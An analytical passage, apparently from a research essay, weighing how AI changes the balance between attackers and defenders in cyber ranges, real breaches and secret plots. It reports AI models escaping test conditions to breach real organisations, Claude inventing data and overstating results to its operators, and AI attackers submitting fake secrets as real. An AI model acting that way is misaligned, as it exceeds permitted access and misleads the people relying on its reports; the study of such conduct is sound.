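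Neither network had defenders or defensive software. The scoring also didn't penalize actions that would have triggered security alerts, so a noisy attacker could score as well as a stealthy one. AISI acknowledged this and concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. The ranges still lacked defenders and alert penalties when AISI described them in July.

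These ranges measured $a$ in the formula while $d$ stayed low and constant, so the rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects a stronger attacker. AISI also expected a ceiling effect, in which ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models, and it set out to build harder ones.

### A hardened network with no security team

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and endpoint protection (software that watches individual machines for malicious activity), according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations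 on computer security, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal of administrative control over the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

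So current AI can overcome a fixed obstacle that experts thought very hard, but the results are much weaker evidence of how it would fare against opponents who respond. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated the intrusion or tried to end it. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows security features, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

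A configuration mistake also helped the models. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as explaining that the models started with more access to internal systems than it had intended, though without login credentials. Zero Energy therefore tested an intruder who was already partly inside the network. AISI also plans to test models that start outside it.

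The time the models took would matter more if a defender were responding. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours, but both have a perfect score. If a security team noticed every intrusion immediately and needed 24 hours to shut it out, only the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would finish in time. Scores on a static test with a generous time limit don't reflect speed, so they could leave out an advantage of AI that matters a lot against an opponent.

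Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. These views are consistent because he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. According to Diario TI, Haigh expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they react in time.

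Some evidence suggests that the models improved mainly in skills that don't help them hide. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tasks. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion. Sol failed Zero Energy, a test with no responding team, every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A model can apparently become far better at such a test while becoming hardly any better at evasion. This is only suggestive, since scores on individual tasks may not predict how well a model stays hidden over a long operation.

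Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result. Perhaps AISI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened", or the configuration mistake mattered more than it appears.

By disabling the safeguards, AISI also removed an opponent that most AI users would face, the company that provides the model. Future users may not face that opponent either. Haigh estimated that open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, would reach comparable ability during 2027. A group using one would have no provider to refuse or monitor its requests.

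### What the monitoring noticed

AISI has also tested models on a copy of its own system, with real monitoring. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging platform, which had the same defences as AISI's research platform but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. One model found a five-step route to other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw.

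A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitoring system identified some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal. The same attack on the same platform could therefore face weak or fairly strong opposition, depending on which monitoring system the organisation had bought.

An alert stops an attacker only if someone acts on it, and AISI describes no attempt to shut the agent out. The exercise therefore shows how visible the agent was, but not whether a security team would have caught it in time. The agent may also have been easier to detect than it needed to be, because the exercise was designed to find flaws, not to test stealth.

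### AI defenders on the network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put a defender on the network. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company where most of the researchers work.

They began with two fairly simple networks and one-hour sessions, counting the "flags" (hidden items on the target machines) that the attacker captured. On the six-machine network, the attacker captured all 6 flags with no defender, 4 when a defender protected one machine, and none when defenders covered every machine. On the thirty-machine network, it captured 20 of 30 with no defender, between 18 and 21 with one machine defended, and none with full coverage. The choice of defending model made almost no difference. Full coverage was also cheap, as a single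 defender controlling the whole network cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session.

The researchers then moved to two networks built for professional exercises, which were more realistic but smaller than the thirty-machine network. On these, they counted the machines that the attacker took over completely.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 6 of 13 | 5 h 4 min |
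| Technology company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | None | 3 of 15 | 4 h 10 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | None | 8 of 15 | 11 h 24 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | None | 3 of 15 | 10 h 5 min |
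| Healthcare provider and government agency | None | 16 (some outside the original 15) | 22 h 18 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

According to the abstract, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55 per cent, but this is true only of the best defence on each network. The 55 per cent is the 6 machines the attacker took from the technology company when Opus 4.6 was defending, divided by the 11 it took in its better undefended session. When alias2-mini was defending, the attacker took 11 again. The researchers also credit one defender on the thirty-machine network with preventing 33 per cent of the captures, although the attacker captured as many flags as it had with no defender.

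### Preparation or response

Even the best results don't show that the defenders won by responding to the attacker. On the two simpler networks, they finished their initial hardening in 3 to 15 minutes. Without a defender, the attacker had needed 22 minutes to capture its first flag on the thirty-machine network and 29 minutes on the six-machine one. Defenders with full coverage had therefore probably closed the gaps before the attacker could use them. An administrator could have done the same work a week earlier, so these defences were closer to advance preparation than to a response.

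On the more realistic networks, defenders had a 30-minute head start, full documentation of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring systems, while the attacker had to work out the layout for itself. Real defenders usually know their network better than an intruder does, but they don't usually get half an hour's warning of an attack.

The clearest response came from Opus 4.6 on the network of the healthcare provider and government agency. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for the next six hours to get round the block but failed. On the technology company's network, the defender changed the passwords, but the monitoring system recorded the new ones and the attacker found them. The defender still made the attack take about three times as long as before, but the attacker gained control of the company's central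 system of user accounts.

When alias2-mini defended the healthcare provider and the agency, it put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the machines under attack, and it never detected the attacker. The attacker still took nothing, mainly because existing protections, such as strong passwords, held. Including this effectively undefended session, an attacker with no effective opponent took 0, 3, 8, 3 and 16 machines on the same network. Some of that variation reflects the length of the sessions, but it also shows how little a single session can establish.

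Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report only one result for each defended condition, and they say that the variation calls for statistical evaluation instead of single runs. The fall from 11 machines to 6 on the technology company's network is particularly uncertain because one undefended session also ended at 6, although crashing workstations limited the attacker in that session. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the fall from 20 flags to 0 on the thirty-machine network, because the drop is much larger and the researchers saw the same result with two defending models and two ways of covering the network.

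The experiment probably made defence look easier than it is. The researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but it was noisy, so they think they overestimated how well defenders detect intruders. When defenders blocked it, the attacker also targeted the defender's machine and the platform that ran the range. The researchers then forbade this, but a real attacker would face no such rule.

The biggest problem is that defenders with full coverage of the thirty-machine network won by making every server unreachable. The scoring did not penalise them for this, although it would stop a real company from doing business as well as keeping intruders out.

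The researchers also have a commercial interest. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes dynamic cyber ranges as "the only viable mechanism" for keeping national defences up to date, yet the paper declares no competing interests. The researchers do describe alias2-mini's failures in detail, but an independent repetition would be stronger evidence than another result from the same company.

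### When services must stay available

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did measure the drawbacks of such defences. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) staged 23 matches between AI teams on a commercial training platform. Each team received an identical vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to protect it while trying to break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model. Teams lost points when their services went down.

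The 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. The defending agents fixed at least one vulnerability in 54.3 per cent of cases, while the attacking agents gained access in 28.3 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The defenders' rate falls to 23.9 per cent if success also requires keeping services fully available, which means that more than half of the successful repairs came with some interruption of service. It falls to 15.2 per cent if the defenders must keep the attackers out as well. Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 per cent.

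Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but the evidence is weak. On the strictest definition of success, defenders succeeded 7 times and attackers 13 times, and with so few matches the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the sides were equal. Fixing one vulnerability and breaking into a machine may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to AI. Every machine had a defender, so there are no undefended matches to compare against to measure how much defenders reduced the attackers' success. The platform has since closed, so nobody can repeat the matches there.

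The experiment is more convincing about the burden of keeping services running. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC makes a similar point. He thinks organisational constraints hold back automated defence more than technical ones do. An organisation can't let AI change its systems freely, because the AI might break them. Chismon therefore expects the threat from AI-enabled attacks to grow and thinks autonomous defence might struggle to keep up.

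Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue instead that gains in attack and defence will match, because both sides draw on the same improving models. They may be right about the models' capabilities, but Chismon's point concerns how much defenders will let the models do. If AI doubles $a$ but organisations can use only enough of it to raise $d$ by half, the attacker's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.57. An experiment that lets both sides use AI equally freely would not capture this advantage.

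### Breaches of real organisations

In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be under test breached several real organisations. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI admitted a combination of its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and had gained access to its production database. It also reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) says that the models escaped their testing conditions, accessed the internet and hacked the organisations independently.

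In these incidents, AI succeeded against live systems that the victims ran for their own purposes. This counters one objection to cyber ranges, that AI might succeed only against networks researchers built to be attacked. OpenAI says Astra, then unreleased, was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face, so weaker models than the ones that solved Zero Energy may be able to compromise live organisations. That would fit Haigh's view that many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

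But a breach shows only that an attacker's chance of success was above zero. It doesn't show how high that chance was, because nobody has published a count of the live systems that agents tried and failed to enter. Breaches are also more likely to come to light than failed attempts. And the incidents don't show how people without AI would have done against the same targets, so they can't be used to estimate uplift.

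Sceptics use real-world evidence to argue the opposite. According to Epoch AI, they point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. This evidence is also weak, because OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some attackers, others may not have tried, and some attacks may not have been reported. Neither the breaches nor the absence of a catastrophe shows how strong an opponent must be to cancel AI's advantage.

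The incidents do show that the timing of a response matters. After them, the NCSC warned that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough. That is right if the harm is done once someone has copied a database. But a group trying to take power would usually need more time after a breach, so defenders who detected the breach late could still stop it.

### AI agents and teams that use AI

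Most of this evidence concerns AI agents working on their own rather than people using AI. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. These tests also had no control arm. The cyber experiments supply at most two of the four results needed to estimate the interaction, and those describe AI alone.

The results for people without AI are missing, and they could change the conclusion. On the thirty-machine network, AI captured 20 flags without a defender and none against full coverage. If people without AI would have captured 5 flags without a defender and none against full coverage, the defenders eliminated an uplift of 15 flags. If they would have captured 20 without a defender, AI provided no uplift even before defenders were added. Full coverage also produces a floor effect, because people without AI can't do worse than AI when AI captures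 nothing.

A team using AI might cope better with an opponent than AI alone does. People could notice that the opponent had detected them, abandon an approach or decide to wait. AISI expected that human guidance could improve the models' results on Zero Energy. But a team that has to check what its AI is doing may lose some of the speed that would let it act before the opponent responds.

The closest thing to such a team in AISI's staging exercise was a security researcher who directed a model and approved each action. The researcher and the autonomous agent found the same serious flaw. But the exercise had no researcher working without AI, and the post gives detection results only for the autonomous agent. The results therefore can't show how much AI helped the researcher or whether having a person direct the model made the intrusion harder to detect.

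### Courts, officials, soldiers and the public

Among the small groups compared earlier, this evidence applies most directly to the company insider. In the staging exercise, an AI agent had the access of an ordinary researcher at an organisation that works with AI, and one of the two monitoring systems flagged nothing. The evidence also covers the computer-based part of an outside group's operation. A head of state or a general mainly faces opposition from courts, officials, soldiers and the public, and none of the experiments included opponents like these.

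AI may not strengthen those opponents in the way it strengthens a network's defenders. A court could use AI to analyse documents and draft rulings faster, but the court's power depends on whether officials and police obey those rulings. An official with AI might issue plausible orders faster than judges could review them. Zero Energy's running times raise the same issue, since a better response is useless if it comes after the matter is decided.

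Institutions also have to keep working while they resist, as the defenders in Balassone's matches had to keep services available. A government could stop most military plots by confining every soldier to barracks, but it could not use its army while they were confined. An exercise that lets officials suspend everything without consequences would exaggerate their strength, as the thirty-machine network did for defenders who could make every server unreachable.

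AI can strengthen both sides equally only if both sides have it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few people keep the most powerful AI to themselves. In that case $a$ rises while $d$ stays the same, and a static experiment with the same AI might predict the uplift fairly well. The cyber matches between equal models are a poor guide to that scenario because they leave out the unequal access that makes it dangerous.

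People can also change sides, which none of the defending agents could do. A soldier who joins a coup both weakens the resistance and strengthens the plotters. Suppose the plotters have a strength of 1 and their opponents 3, giving the plotters a 0.25 chance of success. If AI doubles the plotters' strength, their chance rises to 0.40. If a third of the opposition joins them instead, each side has a strength of 2, which raises the plotters' chance further, to 0.50.

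AI's effect on such an attempt could therefore depend heavily on whether it changes whom people support. It might help plotters persuade soldiers, or help a government expose the plotters. It might also make soldiers less willing to join if they suspect the plotters will replace them with machines afterwards. Many people decide partly by guessing what others will do, so a small change in how strong each side appears could shift the support of a large part of the public or the army at once. Neither a contest formula with fixed strengths nor a network whose defenders follow their instructions can represent these shifts.

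## Secrecy and counterintelligence

A soldier who refuses to join a plot can also report it, so plotters try to tell as few people as possible. This limits them even if nobody is looking for them, because they can't advertise for an engineer, ask a stranger to check their plan or practise in public. Here, secrecy means what plotters give up to stay hidden, and counterintelligence means other people's efforts to find and mislead them, for example by recruiting informants, reading records or planting false information.

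Researchers can impose secrecy with a rule, such as forbidding a team to consult outsiders. Counterintelligence also requires a person, or at least a system, that watches the team and responds to what the team does. The two are worth treating separately because AI could make secrecy easier, by replacing people who might talk, while giving investigators new records to read.

### What hiding costs an organisation

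The most detailed account of these drawbacks of secrecy comes from research on terrorist groups. Shapiro (2013), in *The terrorist's dilemma*, treats them as ordinary organisations, except that their leaders have to control members while keeping them hidden. He drew on more than a hundred memoirs and on internal documents from al-Qaeda in Iraq.

Marone (2014), reviewing the book, describes two resulting trade-offs, one of which is between security and efficiency. Leaders have to trust members with money, and some members waste it or keep it. Leaders could demand receipts, but investigators might find them. Some groups demanded them anyway. According to *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008), al-Qaeda units in Africa had to file detailed expense reports in the early 1990s.

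The other trade-off is between security and control. People who are good at violence often want more of it than their leaders do, and people in hiding often know less about its political effects. In 2005, leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq wrote to a cell in Ramadi, telling it to stop killing people other than spies, soldiers and police because the public would otherwise turn against the group. They also ordered the cell's leader to attend a meeting two days later. The letter and the meeting gave the leaders more control, but each also risked exposing the group. The letter did end up in an American database of captured documents, from which Shapiro quotes it.

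His model treats this as the leader's decision whether to send a message. The leader knows the politically best action, $\theta$. The operative does not, and would in any case prefer $\theta - d$, where $d$ measures how far their aims differ. A message gives the operative better information but raises the risk that the government identifies the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operative acts usefully 50 per cent of the time without instructions and 90 per cent of the time with them. If the government intercepts 20 per cent of messages, and interception ends the attempt, sending instructions raises the chance of useful action from 0.50 to 0.72. If it intercepts more than about 44 per cent, the leader does better to stay silent.

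Marone lists four conditions that determine how severe the trade-offs are: how far members' aims diverge, how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which actions help, and how much pressure the government applies. Even a group that fully trusts its members could face a trade-off if they don't know what is going on outside.

The evidence isn't a random sample, because captured papers come only from groups that kept records and failed to protect them. Memoirs have their own biases, although Shapiro argues that former members are more likely to play down internal quarrels than to exaggerate them. Anita McGahan, in Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), reports his conclusion that secrecy normally hampers such groups enough to stop them from operating effectively. If so, a control arm that works in the open overstates how well plotters without AI would perform.

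The Provisional IRA doesn't fit the theory well, because it reorganised between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new organisational technology, which he thinks is rare. Marone asks what counts as such technology, and whether the trade-offs are less rigid than the book claims. AI could be such a technology, since it might do work that would otherwise need members, who may want a share of the money or have their own views on strategy. If so, the trade-offs that past groups faced would be a poor guide to those that future groups will face.

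### Who talks to whom, and for how long

Secrecy also affects how a group is organized. In *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) reconstructed who communicated with whom in three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment. They concluded that the need for concealment shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency did, though the amount of information the conspirators had to process also mattered.

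*The Efficiency/Security Trade-Off in Criminal Networks* (Morselli, Giguère and Petit, 2007) compares the network of the 9/11 hijackers with a drug-importing network. It argues that drug traffickers organise for efficiency because they need regular payoffs, whereas terrorists organise for security because they can wait longer before they act. A group planning to seize power is probably more like the hijackers in this respect, since it also works towards a single event and earns little on the way.

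If members of such a group avoid contact with one another, each has less help. AI might then be more useful to them than to RAND's cells of three, whose members could talk to one another freely.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, adds the element of time. He built a simple model of how likely a conspiracy is to fail, given how many people take part and how long it lasts. He estimated the model's parameters from known scandals and then applied it to popular beliefs, such as the belief that the moon landings were a hoax. The simplest model of this kind gives each of $n$ people the same independent rate $\lambda$ of exposing the secret. The chance of exposure within $t$ years is then

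$$1 - e^{-\lambda n t}$$

The chance of exposure here depends only on the total number of person-years. If $\lambda$ is 0.02 a year, 20 people have a 33 per cent chance of exposure within one year and 4 people have an 8 per cent chance. But if the 4 people need five years to do the same work, their chance is also 33 per cent. The leak calculation in the ten-stage example assumed that a small group with AI gets the whole benefit of having fewer members, which is true only if it works about as fast as the large group.

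A model like this is not a reliable source of numbers for a small plot. Known scandals are secrets that came out, so they can't show how many others were kept. People's chances of talking also aren't independent, because one arrest can lead to others. A faked moon landing would have needed a huge workforce, most of whom took the job for ordinary reasons, while plotters can choose confidants for their loyalty. With careful selection, the real rate could be much lower than 2 per cent, but it could also be much higher if even one member is an informant.

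### Why a secretive group might gain more from AI

Secrecy cuts a group off from outsiders who would otherwise help it, and AI may partly replace them. In the earlier example, teams without AI average 5 out of 10 and teams with AI average 6. A ban on outside advice might lower the first average by two points and the second by only half a point, because teams with AI can still ask it for advice. Secrecy would then make the task harder for both groups but raise the uplift from 1 point to 2.5.

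Recruiting is risky even if no member later talks. If one in five people refuses to join, a group that needs sixteen recruits has to approach about twenty. The four who refuse then know about the plot but have no stake in it. A group that used AI for the same work wouldn't have to approach anyone. At Procter & Gamble, one person with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two people without it. For plotters, that would be a clear gain, because the second person could also have been a witness.

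AI might also reduce the need to bargain for accomplices' loyalty. Human accomplices want money, promises of office or a say in the plan, and if they don't get them, they may leave with everything they know. In Shapiro's terms, AI with no aims of its own would set $d$, the gap between leaders' and agents' preferences, to zero. Leaders could give it full instructions without worrying that it would prefer a different target or steal the funds.

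That last argument holds only if AI reliably does what its user wants. The models that breached real organisations during tests did so without permission, and such an action could expose a group as easily as an indiscreet member. Models also refuse requests, as one of RAND's two did, and a refusal may alert the provider. So $d$ may be small for AI, but plotters wouldn't know how small until something went wrong.

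### Why it might gain less

The main argument on the other side is that when a group uses a company's AI service, the company may hold the text of the group's requests and the AI's responses. A human adviser remembers less and may have reasons to keep quiet, while the company has no loyalty to the group and a business reason to look for misuse.

With $\lambda$ at 0.02 a year, the exposure formula implies that replacing 20 people with 4 people and an AI lowers the yearly chance that a member leaks from 33 to 8 per cent. The smaller group is safer overall only if the AI provider's chance of exposing it within the year is below about 27 per cent. Nobody has published an estimate of this chance, and it must vary a lot with what the group asks the AI to do.

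A group that relies on one provider can also lose its AI help all at once, because the provider can close every member's account. If one human accomplice leaves, the others can go on working. Running a model on the group's own machines would avoid this problem, but the group would have to acquire and maintain them, which is hard for outsiders and adds suppliers who might notice something.

Secrecy also gives AI's mistakes more time to do damage. A company can ask a specialist to check an AI's answer, but plotters who do so let another person in on the secret. They may have to rely on their own judgement, which the Procter & Gamble experiment suggested AI may even weaken.

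Secrecy also limits practice. In the ten-stage example, practice with AI doubled the difference between the two arms. Plotters can practise using AI on innocent work, but they would probably get only part of that gain, because they can't openly rehearse the operation or ask experienced people what went wrong.

### An operation that its provider noticed

Some of these arguments applied in a real hacking campaign, which the AI company Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers used Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

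The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. This supports the idea that AI can reduce the number of people an operation needs, at least for its computer-based work.

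The campaign also shows that a provider can uncover an operation run through its model. The operators misled Claude about their purpose for long enough to start the campaign, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

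Claude also gave its operators false reports, frequently overstating its findings and occasionally inventing data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it told them. A professional hacking team can test a password in seconds, but plotters might find it much harder to test an AI's claim that a certain official would support them.

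We can't tell from this case how much AI helped, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have breached without it. We also can't calculate a detection rate, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and can't count the operations it failed to notice. The company benefits from presenting its model as capable and its monitoring as effective, though its admission that Claude made things up doesn't help either claim.

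An online catalogue of threat research lists a later Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), with 37 labels like GTG-1002, so that case was not isolated. The number of labels suggests that providers now often detect misuse, but it doesn't show what share of misuse they detect.

Detection also came after at least some of the intrusions had succeeded. As with the breaches of 2026, that is too late to prevent data theft but might be early enough to stop a longer plot, especially if its members lived where the police could arrest them.

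### Insiders, officials and outside groups

The argument that secrecy makes AI more valuable is strongest for a company insider. The head of an AI project already has models and computing power, so no outside provider can cut off access. Any colleague who learns the real purpose of the work could become a whistle-blower, and with AI that could do those colleagues' jobs, the plot would need far fewer of them. Records would still exist, but they would belong to the insider's own company, so they would limit the insider only if someone independent read them and had the authority to act.

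An official plotting a coup has less to hide than other plotters and can train soldiers openly, so provider records and the lack of rehearsal matter less. But secrecy still keeps the official from finding out who is loyal, because asking an officer about a coup reveals it. AI would be very valuable if it made some of those officers unnecessary, but it would not help with this problem if it only improved the official's plans.

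Both arguments apply strongly to an outside group. It has the most to fear from informants, so it gains a lot from having fewer members. But it depends on someone else's AI or on equipment it has to buy, and it has few people who can check the results. Which effect is larger depends on the leak rate per person and the provider's detection rate, and neither is known. GTG-1002 is only a partial guide, because its state backing protected its members from much of what an outside group would face after discovery.

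### Professional hackers among decoys

Investigators can mislead operators as well as look for them. Computer security again provides the best experiments, because defenders there routinely plant fake machines, files or passwords as decoys. A decoy can waste an intruder's time, and because it has no legitimate use, anyone who touches it is probably an intruder.

Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed the Tularosa study, the largest experiment on people, and hired more than 130 professional red-teamers, who attack organisations' networks to find weaknesses for them. The participants had no AI. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of 123 of them.

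Each participant spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. The researchers randomly varied whether the network also contained 50 decoys and whether the instructions warned of possible deception. The decoys looked real in a scan but didn't respond to anything else, so every attack on them failed. The table gives the average number of successful exploits (break-ins through a known weakness) that participants reported.

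| | No warning | Warning of possible deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 50 decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The difference between the rows is statistically significant. The paper also gives an overall average of 1.4 for the participants who faced decoys, which doesn't fit the separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants also targeted fewer real machines when decoys were present, about 23 on average compared with 32 without them. With decoys present, 52 per cent of the commands that included a machine's address were aimed at a decoy.

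The decoys were even better at detecting attackers. Every participant who faced them set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. But no security team was watching, so the study doesn't show how often an alert would have come early enough to act on.

Participants who were warned about decoys first touched one after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning made people look for the deception. But only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the warned participants made less progress, but those participants may also have been more careful.

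The warning had no statistically significant effect on people who faced no decoys, although some of them still blamed deception for their failures, and one complained that the network was "filled with deception". Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. Suspicion therefore causes mistakes of its own, which an experiment without deception leaves out.

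Participants faced no real consequences, and more than half said that a job of this kind usually takes at least a week. With more time and more to lose, they might have been more careful. But the decoys were simple, and the researchers expect more convincing ones to work better.

### AI agents among decoys

Experiments on AI attackers have multiplied since 2025, and their results differ widely. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes decoys that change their answers as an attack develops. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had an AI plan decoys for each web application in advance. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested a much smaller model. The table shows how often the attacker reached the real target.

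| Experiment | Attacker | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentTrap* | Eight AI agents | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| Roh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, new applications | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi | Small model, after repair of the weakness | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The large reductions in the Roh experiments came partly from redirecting attackers. Once an attacker touched a decoy or gave itself away in some other way, the system sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX succeeded against the copy for 14 of the 40 original applications and 12 of the 20 new ones, while the real target stayed safe. The reduction in the *AgentTrap* experiment was much smaller.

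Roh and colleagues did not test blocking the attackers that the system recognised, so their results can't show that deception works better than blocking. They also ran each attack only once per condition, and nine of ARTEX's 40 runs against the basic decoys were missing or invalid. Recognition was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the system always had information about which requests came from the same attacker.

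Ghifiardi separated the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs. When the application leaked a real key, the small model stole the data in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the leak, the model never succeeded, with or without a fake key in place of the real one. The fake key therefore prevented no additional thefts, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. This was one independent researcher's test of one artificial application, and a stronger model might have found another way in.

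The result still matters for how one scores secrecy. If the score counts only stolen data, the repaired application gets the same score with or without the fake key. But without the key, a covert group fails unnoticed and can try something else, whereas with it the defenders know about the attempt.

Bait can also cause false alarms. In one of Ghifiardi's other tests, an AI agent with legitimate access took the bait even though it already had the correct key. Investigators who treat every such event as proof of an attack will sometimes accuse the wrong party, and more often as ordinary users hand more work to AI.

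Simple decoys may not fool current models for long. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed decoys affected fewer than a fifth of an AI attacker's steps on average. Their system, which generated new decoys in response to the attacker's actions, absorbed 49.9 per cent of them. They tested four models on 15 web applications, with three attempts at each, and no model broke into a real one. Whether an AI attacker recognises a decoy can also depend on its instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent recognised 97 per cent of fake systems when its prompt prepared it for them and 19 per cent otherwise.

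Some AI attackers also reported planted secrets as genuine. ARTEX did so on 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys, and in 20 of those cases it hadn't broken into anything. In five reports it correctly called one item a decoy but still presented another as real. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers had different instructions, and the researchers recorded their answers differently, so the models alone may not explain the contrast. But a group that can't get outside checks would suffer more from an assistant like ARTEX, which could lead the group to believe that a failed step had succeeded.

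Decoys can also lead investigators to the people using the AI. In 18.8 per cent of runs, the *AgentTrap* decoys induced the attacking agent to hand over the key to its operator's AI account. The AI provider could presumably use such a key to find the account's records, so decoys and provider monitoring could reinforce each other.

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested AI attackers on realistic copies of networks and found that they could spend 88 to 92 per cent of their commands on decoy machines. In the Tularosa study, professionals aimed 52 per cent of their commands that contained an address at decoys. The gap might mean that decoys fool AI more easily than people, in which case deception would reduce uplift, but it might also reflect differences in the networks, decoys and ways of counting. A sound comparison would test people with and without AI on the same network, with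 and without decoys, and none of these experiments did that.

### Secrecy costs that an experiment could score

Researchers could impose several of these burdens without giving teams anything real to hide. They could let teams consult outside specialists, but each consultation would carry a small chance, set in advance, that the specialist informs the opponent. Recruiting an extra member could carry the same kind of risk. The odds would be identical for teams with and without AI, and the experiment would show whether teams with AI make fewer of these contacts.

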